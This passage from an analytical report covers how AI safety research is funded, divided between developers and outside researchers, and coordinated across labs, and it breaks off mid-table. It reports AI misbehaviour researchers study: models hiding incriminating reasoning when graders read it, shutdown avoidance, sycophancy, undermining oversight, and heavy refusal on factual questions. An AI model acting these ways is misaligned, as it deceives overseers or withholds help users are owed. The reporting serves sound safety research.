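A funder decides fastest on people it already wants to support. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on safety. Resolution's grant took six weeks. An ordinary applicant to the 2025 call could expect a first answer in two weeks and a decision about two months after submitting a full proposal, if everything ran on time.

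Deciding quickly on famous applicants isn't necessarily unfair, since Tsimerman's record took less checking than a stranger's would. But a grantmaker who has to judge people quickly will rely on colleagues' opinions, and those colleagues mostly know people like themselves. Coefficient Giving uses public calls, referral bounties and scouts to try to find people outside those circles. A bounty probably extends the network only to friends of friends, while a public call is open to people with no contacts in the field, provided that staff read their applications.

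Other funders are slower. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due from September to November. That is too late for a researcher whose salary ends in August. When a reader complained that Lightcone Commons would also keep people waiting two to five months, Habryka replied that the wait would average about two months after the first round and that direct grants would be faster. He also hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the wait for a typical decision to two or three weeks.

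Rejected applicants also complain that they seldom learn what their proposals lacked. Some want funders to publish a scoring sheet, as many government programmes do. The AI Security Institute comes closest, with five stated criteria. Grantmakers worry that applicants would tailor their proposals to the score, and Hazell adds that a badly worded email from a grantmaker can do more damage than intended. But if a proposal was rejected because nobody had time to read it, an applicant who gets a vague refusal may wrongly conclude that the idea was bad and give it up. Funders could at least tell applicants whether they rejected the idea or had no time to read the proposal.

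### Grantees with one funder

Resolution starts with a single funder, Coefficient Giving, and says it wants to raise money from a mix of sources once it has shown results. Few others could take over if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it. The $160 million is about eight times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all applicants in 2024, and more than five times what that fund expects to give this year.

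The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having several funders protects an organisation less if one of them provides most of the money, so the useful figure is the share of next year's budget that the largest funder pays. Losing a funder that pays 30% might force a hiring freeze, while losing one that pays 90% would probably force the organisation to close.

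A big funder can give grantees time to find other money by promising a final year of reduced payments if it decides to stop. Bill-splitting on Lightcone Commons may help smaller groups by bringing several donors into the same grant. But if those donors all follow the same evaluator, a group can lose most of its money at once when that evaluator's opinion changes.

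## Dividing the work between developers and outside researchers

Even when a proposal is good, a funder has to decide whether the work should be done outside a developer. Developers make a similar decision when they choose which problems to leave to outside researchers.

### Five questions about a project

Outside researchers need a developer's help with projects that depend on unreleased models or training runs. For example, testing whether a particular reward taught a model to hide its reasoning requires seeing the reward, and preferably training the model again without it. Many other projects need only an open-weight model, or are theoretical and need no model at all.

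In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to predict which safety research developers would do on their own, based on three incentives. Safety work can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. For example, training on human preferences makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult customers, so companies don't need charitable funding to do it.

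Some safety research is worth more when someone independent of the developer does it, while other work, such as a mathematical proof, is worth the same whoever does it. For example, if OpenAI tests its own model and finds it safe, a sceptical regulator learns less than she would from an outsider who ran the same test.

A funder can combine these considerations in a rough formula:

value added by an outside project = *V* × *q* × (1 − *p* × *c*)

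Here *V* is what the result would be worth, and *q* is the chance that outsiders get it. The chance that a developer would produce and share the same result anyway is *p*, and *c* is the fraction of the value that survives when the result comes from the developer. The following numbers are invented:

| Project | *q* | *p* | *c* | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better filter for dangerous requests | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 *V* |
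| A study of how different companies' AI agents interact | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.27 *V* |
| A check on a company's claim that its model is safe | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.48 *V* |

If the three results are equally valuable, the check is the best use of a grant, even though the company is certain to run its own check. The filter is the worst use, although outsiders have a fair chance of building it.

Capability spillover is the extent to which safety research also makes models more powerful. Developers will probably pay for a technique with a large spillover because it improves their products. If an outsider develops it and publishes the details, the least careful developer gets the improvement too. A funder therefore has two reasons not to support such work, unless the safety benefit justifies giving the technique to every developer.

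Outside research groups can afford to study a finished model but not to train a leading one. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues focused on companies that were already using tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing to train models. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call mostly offered grants of up to $5 million.

### Four projects

| Question | Test of a new model before release | Theory of oversight | Interpretability tool | Review of a company's risk report |
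|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs unreleased models or training runs? | Yes | Not until someone tries it in training | Only to check it on the strongest models | Needs confidential evidence |
| Would a developer do it anyway? | Yes | In part | Yes | It can't supply an outside opinion |
| Does its value depend on independence? | In part | Little | Little | Almost entirely |
| Capability spillover | Low | Moderate | Low to moderate | None |
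| Can outsiders pay for the compute? | Usually | Yes, unless AI systems do much of the research | Yes, on open-weight models | Yes |

The developer should run the main tests of a new model, because it has the model longest and can fix what it finds. Outside researchers add most by repeating a few of the most important tests and by trying attacks the company's staff didn't think of. If they have only a few days, they should choose which tests to repeat before they get access to the model.

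Outside researchers are well suited to theoretical work on AI oversight. Without using an AI model, a mathematician can work out when an honest debater beats a dishonest one. Google DeepMind does some of this work, but a company that needs a method by 2030 has reason to drop an idea that might take ten years. The theory then has to be tested in real training, and only a developer can do that at full scale, so an outside theorist should find an interested team at a company before finishing the proof.

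Interpretability tools are the hardest work to assign to either group. Delaney and colleagues thought academics were well placed to build them, because improving the techniques doesn't require the largest models and the results can be published. Developers build them too, so an outsider who only refines a popular tool is probably duplicating someone's work. Since Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards work that produces results sooner, slower attempts to explain how models work may now need more outside funding.

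In a risk report, a company explains how dangerous it thinks its model is and why it considers the danger acceptable. Reviewing the report takes little compute but a lot of cooperation from the company, because the evidence that would change a reviewer's mind is usually confidential. Outside researchers should do the review, with access to that evidence.

### Who publishes what

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model that read titles and abstracts, they classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

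Each institution gets credit for a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On that basis, safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Across all generative AI papers, those from companies averaged 78 citations and those from universities 22.

Citations measure attention, which depends partly on whose model is famous. The data also leave out nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, papers that appear only on Meta's website, and the about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training with human feedback. Strauss and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2026, but its data still end in March 2025.

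The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, so these three companies contributed to at most a tenth of the safety papers.

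The known safety organisations and funders don't account for most of the rest either, since only about 150 of 954 safety papers in 2026 had a detectable tie to any of them. Most of the growth therefore comes from researchers who may never have read a funder's agenda. Conference counts leave out much of what developers and nonprofits release as reports and blog posts, so the true share from both is higher.

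*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at under 5% of staff in each of five large companies, and under 1% in one of them.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) estimated how the safety share of companies' publications changed over time. An AI model sorted the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities or other subjects. OpenAI's safety share was rising and Anthropic's had fallen steadily. That contradicts the two companies' reputations, but Anthropic may just have begun to publicise its products more. The estimate also gives every publication equal weight, whether it announces a coding tool or reports a year of alignment research.

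### Topics that developers leave alone

Delaney and colleagues categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, reading each abstract themselves. The table shows their results alongside those for the conference papers. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Topic | Share of the three developers' papers | Share of the conferences' safety papers |
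|---|---|---|
| Training with feedback, including oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness to attacks and odd inputs | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% | 2% |
| Models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1% | 0.2% |
| AI control | 0% | 0.4% |

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little additional reason to work on three topics: interactions between AI systems, models made to misbehave, and "safety by design", which means building systems that come with proofs of how they will behave. They warned that progress on these topics could be slow without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme now funds safety-by-design work. Delaney and colleagues left AI control off the list, although the companies had published nothing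 on it, which implies that they expected companies to take it up. That forecast looks good, since by August 2026 Anthropic was running monitors over every action of its internal agents.

Outside researchers don't reliably cover the topics that companies neglect. The conference papers concentrate on interpretability and training with feedback almost as heavily as the companies' papers do, so working outside a company doesn't ensure that a researcher's topic is neglected.

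Strauss and colleagues were more worried about what happens after a model's release. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other risks of everyday use, and found them in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and 6 on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, compared with 53 and 16 from the universities. No paper in the sample covered people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, and only four dealt with the moderation and filtering that companies put around their models.

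Strauss and colleagues blame this partly on a preoccupation with remote catastrophes and partly on commercial incentives, because the companies that hold records of real use have the least reason to publish what goes wrong. The incentive argument is convincing for companies but doesn't explain why universities scored only two points higher. Lack of data probably does, since academics aren't allowed to read the companies' records of conversations. Strauss and colleagues proposed giving vetted academics limited, privacy-protected samples of these records, giving accredited auditors more access, and legally protecting companies that share them.

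The keyword search is crude, and a company may study persuasion carefully without publishing a paper on it. Funders also disagree about whether these topics belong in AI safety. For those who think they do, these topics are a better use of outside funding than another interpretability tool, if researchers can get the data.

### Credits, seats and fellowships

The easiest kind of access for outside researchers to get is free or cheap use of a public model. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten schemes that offer models or compute to academics, based on their public pages as of 19 September 2026. Developers ran six, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits for outside researchers. An American public programme, two universities and a consortium in Connecticut ran the other four. Most of these schemes serve science in general, so safety researchers compete for them with researchers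 in other fields, such as chemistry.

Lavinda expected to find hidden requirements that only a well-staffed university could meet, but found just three across the ten schemes. Nine schemes stated who could apply, but six of the ten didn't say how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it. Eight or nine, depending on how one read the terms, didn't make clear that a winner could start work without further approval from her university.

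Lavinda, a chemist, won a 25-seat workspace from one provider for her research team, but her university's rules required a review of even free AI tools. She requested a review and received an automated ticket number, but eighteen days later nobody had replied. A provider that measures success by the number of awards would have counted hers as one, though a single case shows only that such delays happen.

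Credits of any size don't help a researcher who, like the postdoc in Utrecht, needs to alter activity inside a closed model.

Developers also pay outside researchers. Anthropic's Fellows programme funds outsiders to do safety research for several months with Anthropic staff as mentors. FAR.AI, which gets part of its money from the developers' joint AI Safety Fund, planned in January 2026 to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to support over 20 fellows a year.

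A fellowship gives a newcomer regular advice from somebody who knows how leading models behave, which credits can't provide. It also influences what the newcomer studies, because mentors tend to suggest problems close to their own. Companies can hire the best fellows afterwards, so a funder who hopes that fellowships will produce a separate body of outside researchers should check where the fellows work two years later.

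### Evaluators inside the building

Developers give the most access to a few invited external evaluators. That access ranges from reading a draft to working at a desk in the company's office.

In 2025 OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights and wanted to estimate how dangerous someone could make the model by training it further. METR (2025) reviewed the method early enough that its advice could still change the experiment. OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of an earlier model. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers, and METR submitted 17 recommendations. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

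METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic that year, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. In September 2026, more than 100 experts signed a letter asking companies to embed evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*.

Such access comes with conditions. OpenAI says it supports evaluators in publishing detailed work after the company reviews it for confidentiality and accuracy.

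### Redwood's review for OpenAI

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, reviewed one of OpenAI's safety claims in 2026. OpenAI had found that the programs grading its models during training sometimes had access to the models' written reasoning, which might teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. OpenAI investigated, concluded that the error had probably done little harm, and sent Redwood a draft of its post about the error.

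Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how Redwood's staff reviewed a draft from OpenAI. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning, and RL is reinforcement learning.) They discussed the draft with OpenAI's staff and published their own assessment about a week after receiving it. At first the reviewer couldn't evaluate key claims because the draft left out crucial facts. OpenAI then added answers to all of the most important questions to the final post, so its readers benefited too.

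OpenAI did not publish how much reinforcement learning it had done, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer called this the post's most important omission. Without it, outsiders could not work out how strongly the error had influenced the model. OpenAI's staff also said that one worrying possibility was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, estimating that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. They found OpenAI's conclusion very reasonable if one trusted the company wherever it had left something out, and a bit weaker if one ignored claims without published evidence. If one assumed that OpenAI had chosen its evidence to persuade, they found the post "absolutely not convincing".

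That is an honest way to report a review with partial access, because readers learn how much of the conclusion rests on trust. Other reviewers could copy it. The arrangement was cheap and quick, and it improved the published evidence. But OpenAI chose the document, the reviewer and the facts to share, so this kind of review can't replace one that a company doesn't control.

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI gave outside researchers more access. Two METR employees and a Redwood employee on contract to METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, focusing on the week from 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers of the OpenAI post that Redwood reviewed had no such assurance.

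According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said that a full investigation would require outsiders to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have the model retrained without parts of the data to see what caused the problem. METR thought this might take weeks or months. Six days is enough for a useful first account of what the models did, but hardly enough to explain how training produced that behaviour.

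### What needs a developer's scale

Redwood's review also contains good evidence for the developers' claim that some safety work needs their scale. To check whether the error had mattered, OpenAI trained one of the affected models again without it, which no outside group could have done.

The reviewer raised a more general difficulty, which is that outside experiments on how training damages written reasoning use little reinforcement learning. Even about one part in 6,700 of OpenAI's training might involve more of it than almost any of these experiments, and on a more capable starting model. An academic who finds that a little pressure does no harm therefore can't be sure the same is true of a real product. The same problem affects most questions about how training shapes behaviour.

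The argument from scale doesn't apply to everything. Debate, for instance, faces mathematical obstacles that more chips won't remove. And a company that cites scale but keeps it secret asks outsiders to accept a claim they can't check.

### Resolution's case for working outside

Resolution, the nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving leads, accepts that some problems are best tackled inside companies. But it argues that companies work mostly reactively, finding bad behaviour and training it away without knowing when the fix will fail. Resolution wants reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in long tasks that nobody can supervise closely.

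One such reason would be a proof that, with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. Such proofs exist for some simple learning programs but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind current AI. Resolution doesn't expect to produce one. It hopes to prove results under stated assumptions about training, then change real training so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

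It also wants to combine theories that small groups now develop separately. In debate, for example, honesty may be the best strategy for both debaters, but training might never reach it. Researchers who study how models change during training could identify the strategies a model is likely to learn, and debate researchers could then design rules that make honesty one of them.

AI systems are expected to do much of this research, but they produce work that looks like progress and isn't. Resolution thinks theory helps to catch it. Suppose, using invented rates, that AI researchers report 100 advances, of which 10 are real. If an experiment passes 90% of the real ones and, by luck, 20% of the false ones, 9 real and 18 false advances remain. A theoretical check with the same error rates then leaves about 8 real and 4 false, raising the share of real advances from a third to more than two thirds.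 This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If the same confused idea suggested both the experiment and the theory, a false advance would pass both.

Others doubt the timing. David Africa (2026) compared AI scores on mathematics and programming tests and tentatively estimated that automated theory might lag automated experiments by 6 to 12 months, so theory would depend on people for longer. AI's mathematical ability has since advanced quickly, and the remaining difficulty is choosing which theorem to prove, as Resolution also points out. Resolution says that AI systems don't yet have this judgement to the degree that the best researchers do, and it is not confident that automation will arrive in time.

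Limited access to new models constrains the plan more severely. Africa reported that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every 129 days. At that rate, if a developer uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, its own researchers have help that can manage tasks about twice as long as the models available to outsiders can. Resolution expects companies to refuse their newest models to groups with weak security, and it wants to be large partly to spread the cost of good security over many projects. It says its grant from Coefficient Giving will put outside research on a more equal footing with developers.

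Resolution gives two reasons for not joining a developer. If it finds only evidence that alignment is hard, it can say so more loudly from outside. It also believes that safety research at developers has narrowed to too few approaches and that urgent work there would draw in its theorists. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers and placed 63% of them under two headings, which is consistent with this narrowing, though the papers are nearly two years older than Resolution's claim.

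Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, while only about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. It acknowledges that it may hire experienced people whom other new organisations need as founders, and it doesn't plan to train beginners.

### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing AI companies of racing towards AI that improves itself (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He had moved from OpenAI earlier that year and worked on training new models, not on safety. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. By then his post had more than 115 million views. He also asked other employees to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer,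 *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026) and left the industry.

Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) gives Coxon's account of why colleagues stay. He wrote that many at OpenAI haven't grasped what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He thinks a private company should not take such a gamble.

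Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly and stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to have one. He judged the risk from present models to be low. His answer shows that a senior employee at Anthropic can say alarming things in public, but not that saying them changes what the company builds.

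A week later Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced that he had left too. He said AI abilities were improving much faster than alignment research, according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*.

In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI models and who was the first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gave general advice on these individual choices. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) told the researchers he had trained that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved, telling himself that any danger was remote and that others would deal with it. His experience is a reason to distrust one's own arguments for staying. Money is another, since Anthropic's stock market listing made many employees millionaires, as CBS News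 pointed out in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* while asking him what researchers should consider.

Bengio also has an interest, since he is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and will need staff. Yeni Şafak reported that Canada and Germany have committed 300 million Canadian dollars (about $214 million) to the effort, so people who take his advice have a place to work.

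The case for staying at an AI company depends on the job. When an engineer like Coxon, who makes models more powerful, leaves, the company has a little less effort going into that work, although it will probably replace him. When a safety researcher leaves, the company does less safety work, and if her project needs training runs, nobody outside can continue it. If all the worried people left, those who remained would also be less likely to object to a dangerous launch. However, OpenAI's Superalignment team had two of the company's most senior researchers and still struggled to get compute.

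There is little evidence that departures change company policy. Coxon's post drew attention, and within days Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow the development of the most powerful models. But Hassabis had already argued for common standards in July.

A safety researcher can apply the five questions to her own work. If the work needs unreleased models and nobody would replace her, leaving the developer would end most of it. If it is theoretical, or its value depends on independence, she may do it better outside. Some projects that now have to be done inside a developer could be done outside if other developers matched Amodei's promise of permanent, employee-level access for outside evaluators.

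## Coordinating agendas across organisations

No developer has to match Amodei's promise of access, and most of what organisations want from each other in AI safety is just as voluntary. They still coordinate, through arrangements that range from shared lists of priorities, which bind nobody, to agreed limits on capability, which would stop a company from training a model it could otherwise sell.

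### A shared list: the Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments to agree on which technical problems in AI safety deserve research. They came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, builds on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. A small planning committee drafted the document and revised it in response to participants' comments. The committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

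The Consensus has three parts:

- Assessment is research on measuring how likely and how serious a harm is.
- Development is research on building systems that do what people intend.
- Control is research on monitoring systems in use and intervening when they go wrong.

For an AI agent that orders drugs for a hospital, assessment research would produce a way to measure how often it places a dangerous order, development research better ways to train it to follow the doctors' intentions, and control research a way to catch a bad order before the pharmacy ships it. The three areas overlap on purpose, so that if one safeguard fails, the others can still prevent a disaster.

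Nobody at the meeting had to drop a project or fund a new one. Seeking consensus also tends to make a list longer, because adding an item is easier than persuading a colleague that her subject doesn't belong. The Consensus therefore doesn't help a funder with $5 million decide what to leave out.

The Singapore Consensus is more useful between countries. It argues that rivals can share some safety work without giving up much competitive advantage, as competing aircraft makers do with information about accidents. A Chinese university and an American foundation can both cite it, which gives their governments less reason to be suspicious of a joint project. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2025) called it a living document and has since issued *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

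### A joint experiment: rivals test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run safety tests on each other's models. No outside body convened them. Each company chose its own tests, ran them on models the other already sold, and published its findings on 27 August.

Anthropic tested for five things, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*:

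- flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes
- reporting users' wrongdoing to outsiders without instructions to do so
- trying to avoid being shut down or replaced
- helping people who want to cause harm
- being able to undermine safety tests and human oversight

The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

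Bowman and colleagues found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, mainly because they helped too readily with simulated requests for things like drug synthesis. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter.

In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they rarely stated falsehoods but were less helpful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse.

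Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is the most believable result, since Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault. A weakness is that each company chose its own tests. Companies mostly test for failures they have already seen in their own models, so both would have missed a fault that neither had thought of.

OpenAI and Anthropic each switched off some of the safeguards around their models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved, and each let the other publish its results. Neither shared unreleased models or training records. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results appeared, so some of the findings described products it was already replacing.

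Rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI nearly disrupted the exercise. On 1 August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude because OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The exercise could survive the dispute because testing a public model requires little from its owner. A joint experiment on training methods would have been much harder to protect from such a dispute.

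### A pooled fund: the Alignment Project

Members of the British-led Alignment Project commit more, because they contribute money that somebody else spends. The AI Security Institute launched the project with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 it had 16 partners and £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the new money at a summit in India, along with grants to about 60 projects in eight countries.

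Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, and first results were due on 17 September, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. If most of the 800 applications arrived near the deadline, staff had to judge more than 110 a day to meet that date. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the 101 shortlisted proposals, and the institute announced the awards about five months after the deadline.

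Ordinary grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients could also get cloud computing and regular advice from one of the institute's researchers. Grants went to people whom a developer might not have thought to hire. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could constrain an AI system's behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

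The contributors don't choose the projects in this process, for good reasons. If each partner picked projects in proportion to its money, OpenAI would choose about 12 of the 60. A mathematician trying to show that OpenAI's favourite method of oversight can't work would have to rely on another partner to choose her proposal, and readers would have reason to doubt any of the 12 that reported results favourable to OpenAI. Sixteen partners would also take a long time to bargain over 101 proposals.

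The separation isn't complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* said the partners might consider paying for projects above the usual limit, which suggests that contributors could have a say in the largest grants. The expert advisory board includes Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the 60 grants. The institute featured LawZero's project in its announcement but didn't mention Bengio's seat on the board or whether he had stayed out of the decision.

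In February the government promised a second funding round for the summer, but by mid-August the AI Security Institute thought one unlikely in 2026 and gave no reason on the project's web page. Money may be one reason. According to the same page, the first round awarded more than £27 million, which is everything the partners had pooled, so a second round would have needed them all to pay again. Staffing may be another, since Geoffrey Irving, the institute's best-known alignment researcher, was by then leading Resolution.

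A pooled fund without an endowment can stop whenever its partners or its host lose interest, even after a successful start. When one such fund stopped, researchers who had prepared proposals over the spring lost that work. A convenor could avoid this by asking contributors to commit to two or three rounds before announcing the first.

### An industry body: the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a permanent body, so the companies on its board don't need a new agreement for each piece of work. Only companies can join, whereas the older Partnership on AI also admits other kinds of organisations.

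The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) divides the Forum's work into four streams: biological risks, hacking, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks that companies use to manage severe risks. None of the four is devoted to alignment. Companies probably find it easier to cooperate against terrorists and thieves, whom they all want to stop, than to compare how they train their models. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their systems, threats and worrying abilities. They give up some secrecy under the agreement but remain free to release whatever they like.

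The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund shows how such a body can lose momentum. Its first donors set it up in October 2023 with just over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* said that the fund would mainly support new tests for dangerous abilities. The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the fund with advice from independent experts, so the companies didn't decide who got the money.

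In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then, which removes one intermediary between the companies and the researchers who test their models. After two rounds of grants, the fund can't have much more than $1 million left, and the Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

Meridian's closure explains the change of manager but not why the donors let the fund run down. One explanation is free riding, which means benefiting from something other people paid for. Suppose a better test for biological risks costs $4 million to develop and is worth $2 million to each of four companies. Together they gain $8 million, so the test is worth developing. But a company that pays the whole bill loses $2 million, while a company that pays nothing and reads the published paper gains $2 million. A company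 gets back only 50 cents of each dollar it contributes.

Free riding can't fully explain companies' contributions to shared funds, because OpenAI gave the Alignment Project more than half as much as the AI Safety Fund had raised from everyone. Perhaps companies get more credit for accepting a government's invitation than for adding to an industry fund. A funder seeking money from companies might therefore raise more if a public body hosted the fund and published each donor's name and contribution.

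### An agreed limit

The strictest commitment that rivals have made together so far is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the six signatories promised four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
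- an outside auditor who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit of that kind. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he suggested that developers measure progress by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining, usually through its logarithm, which researchers also call the loss:

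log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is about 0.77. A lower average is better.

OpenAI's figures for loss per token fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects more surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%. These differences look tiny, and he admits that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which value.

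He wants developers to promise not to pass a common limit until researchers reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He proposes this because he thinks AI could start producing major advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up.

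Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would use perplexity alongside other tests. A developer would have to show that it can still monitor its models before they pass the first threshold.

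The plan names no limit or date, and Reuters reported that it didn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### The dispute over the yardstick

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he argued against basing a limit on it.

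His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese-language account of his post, gives the figures below. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
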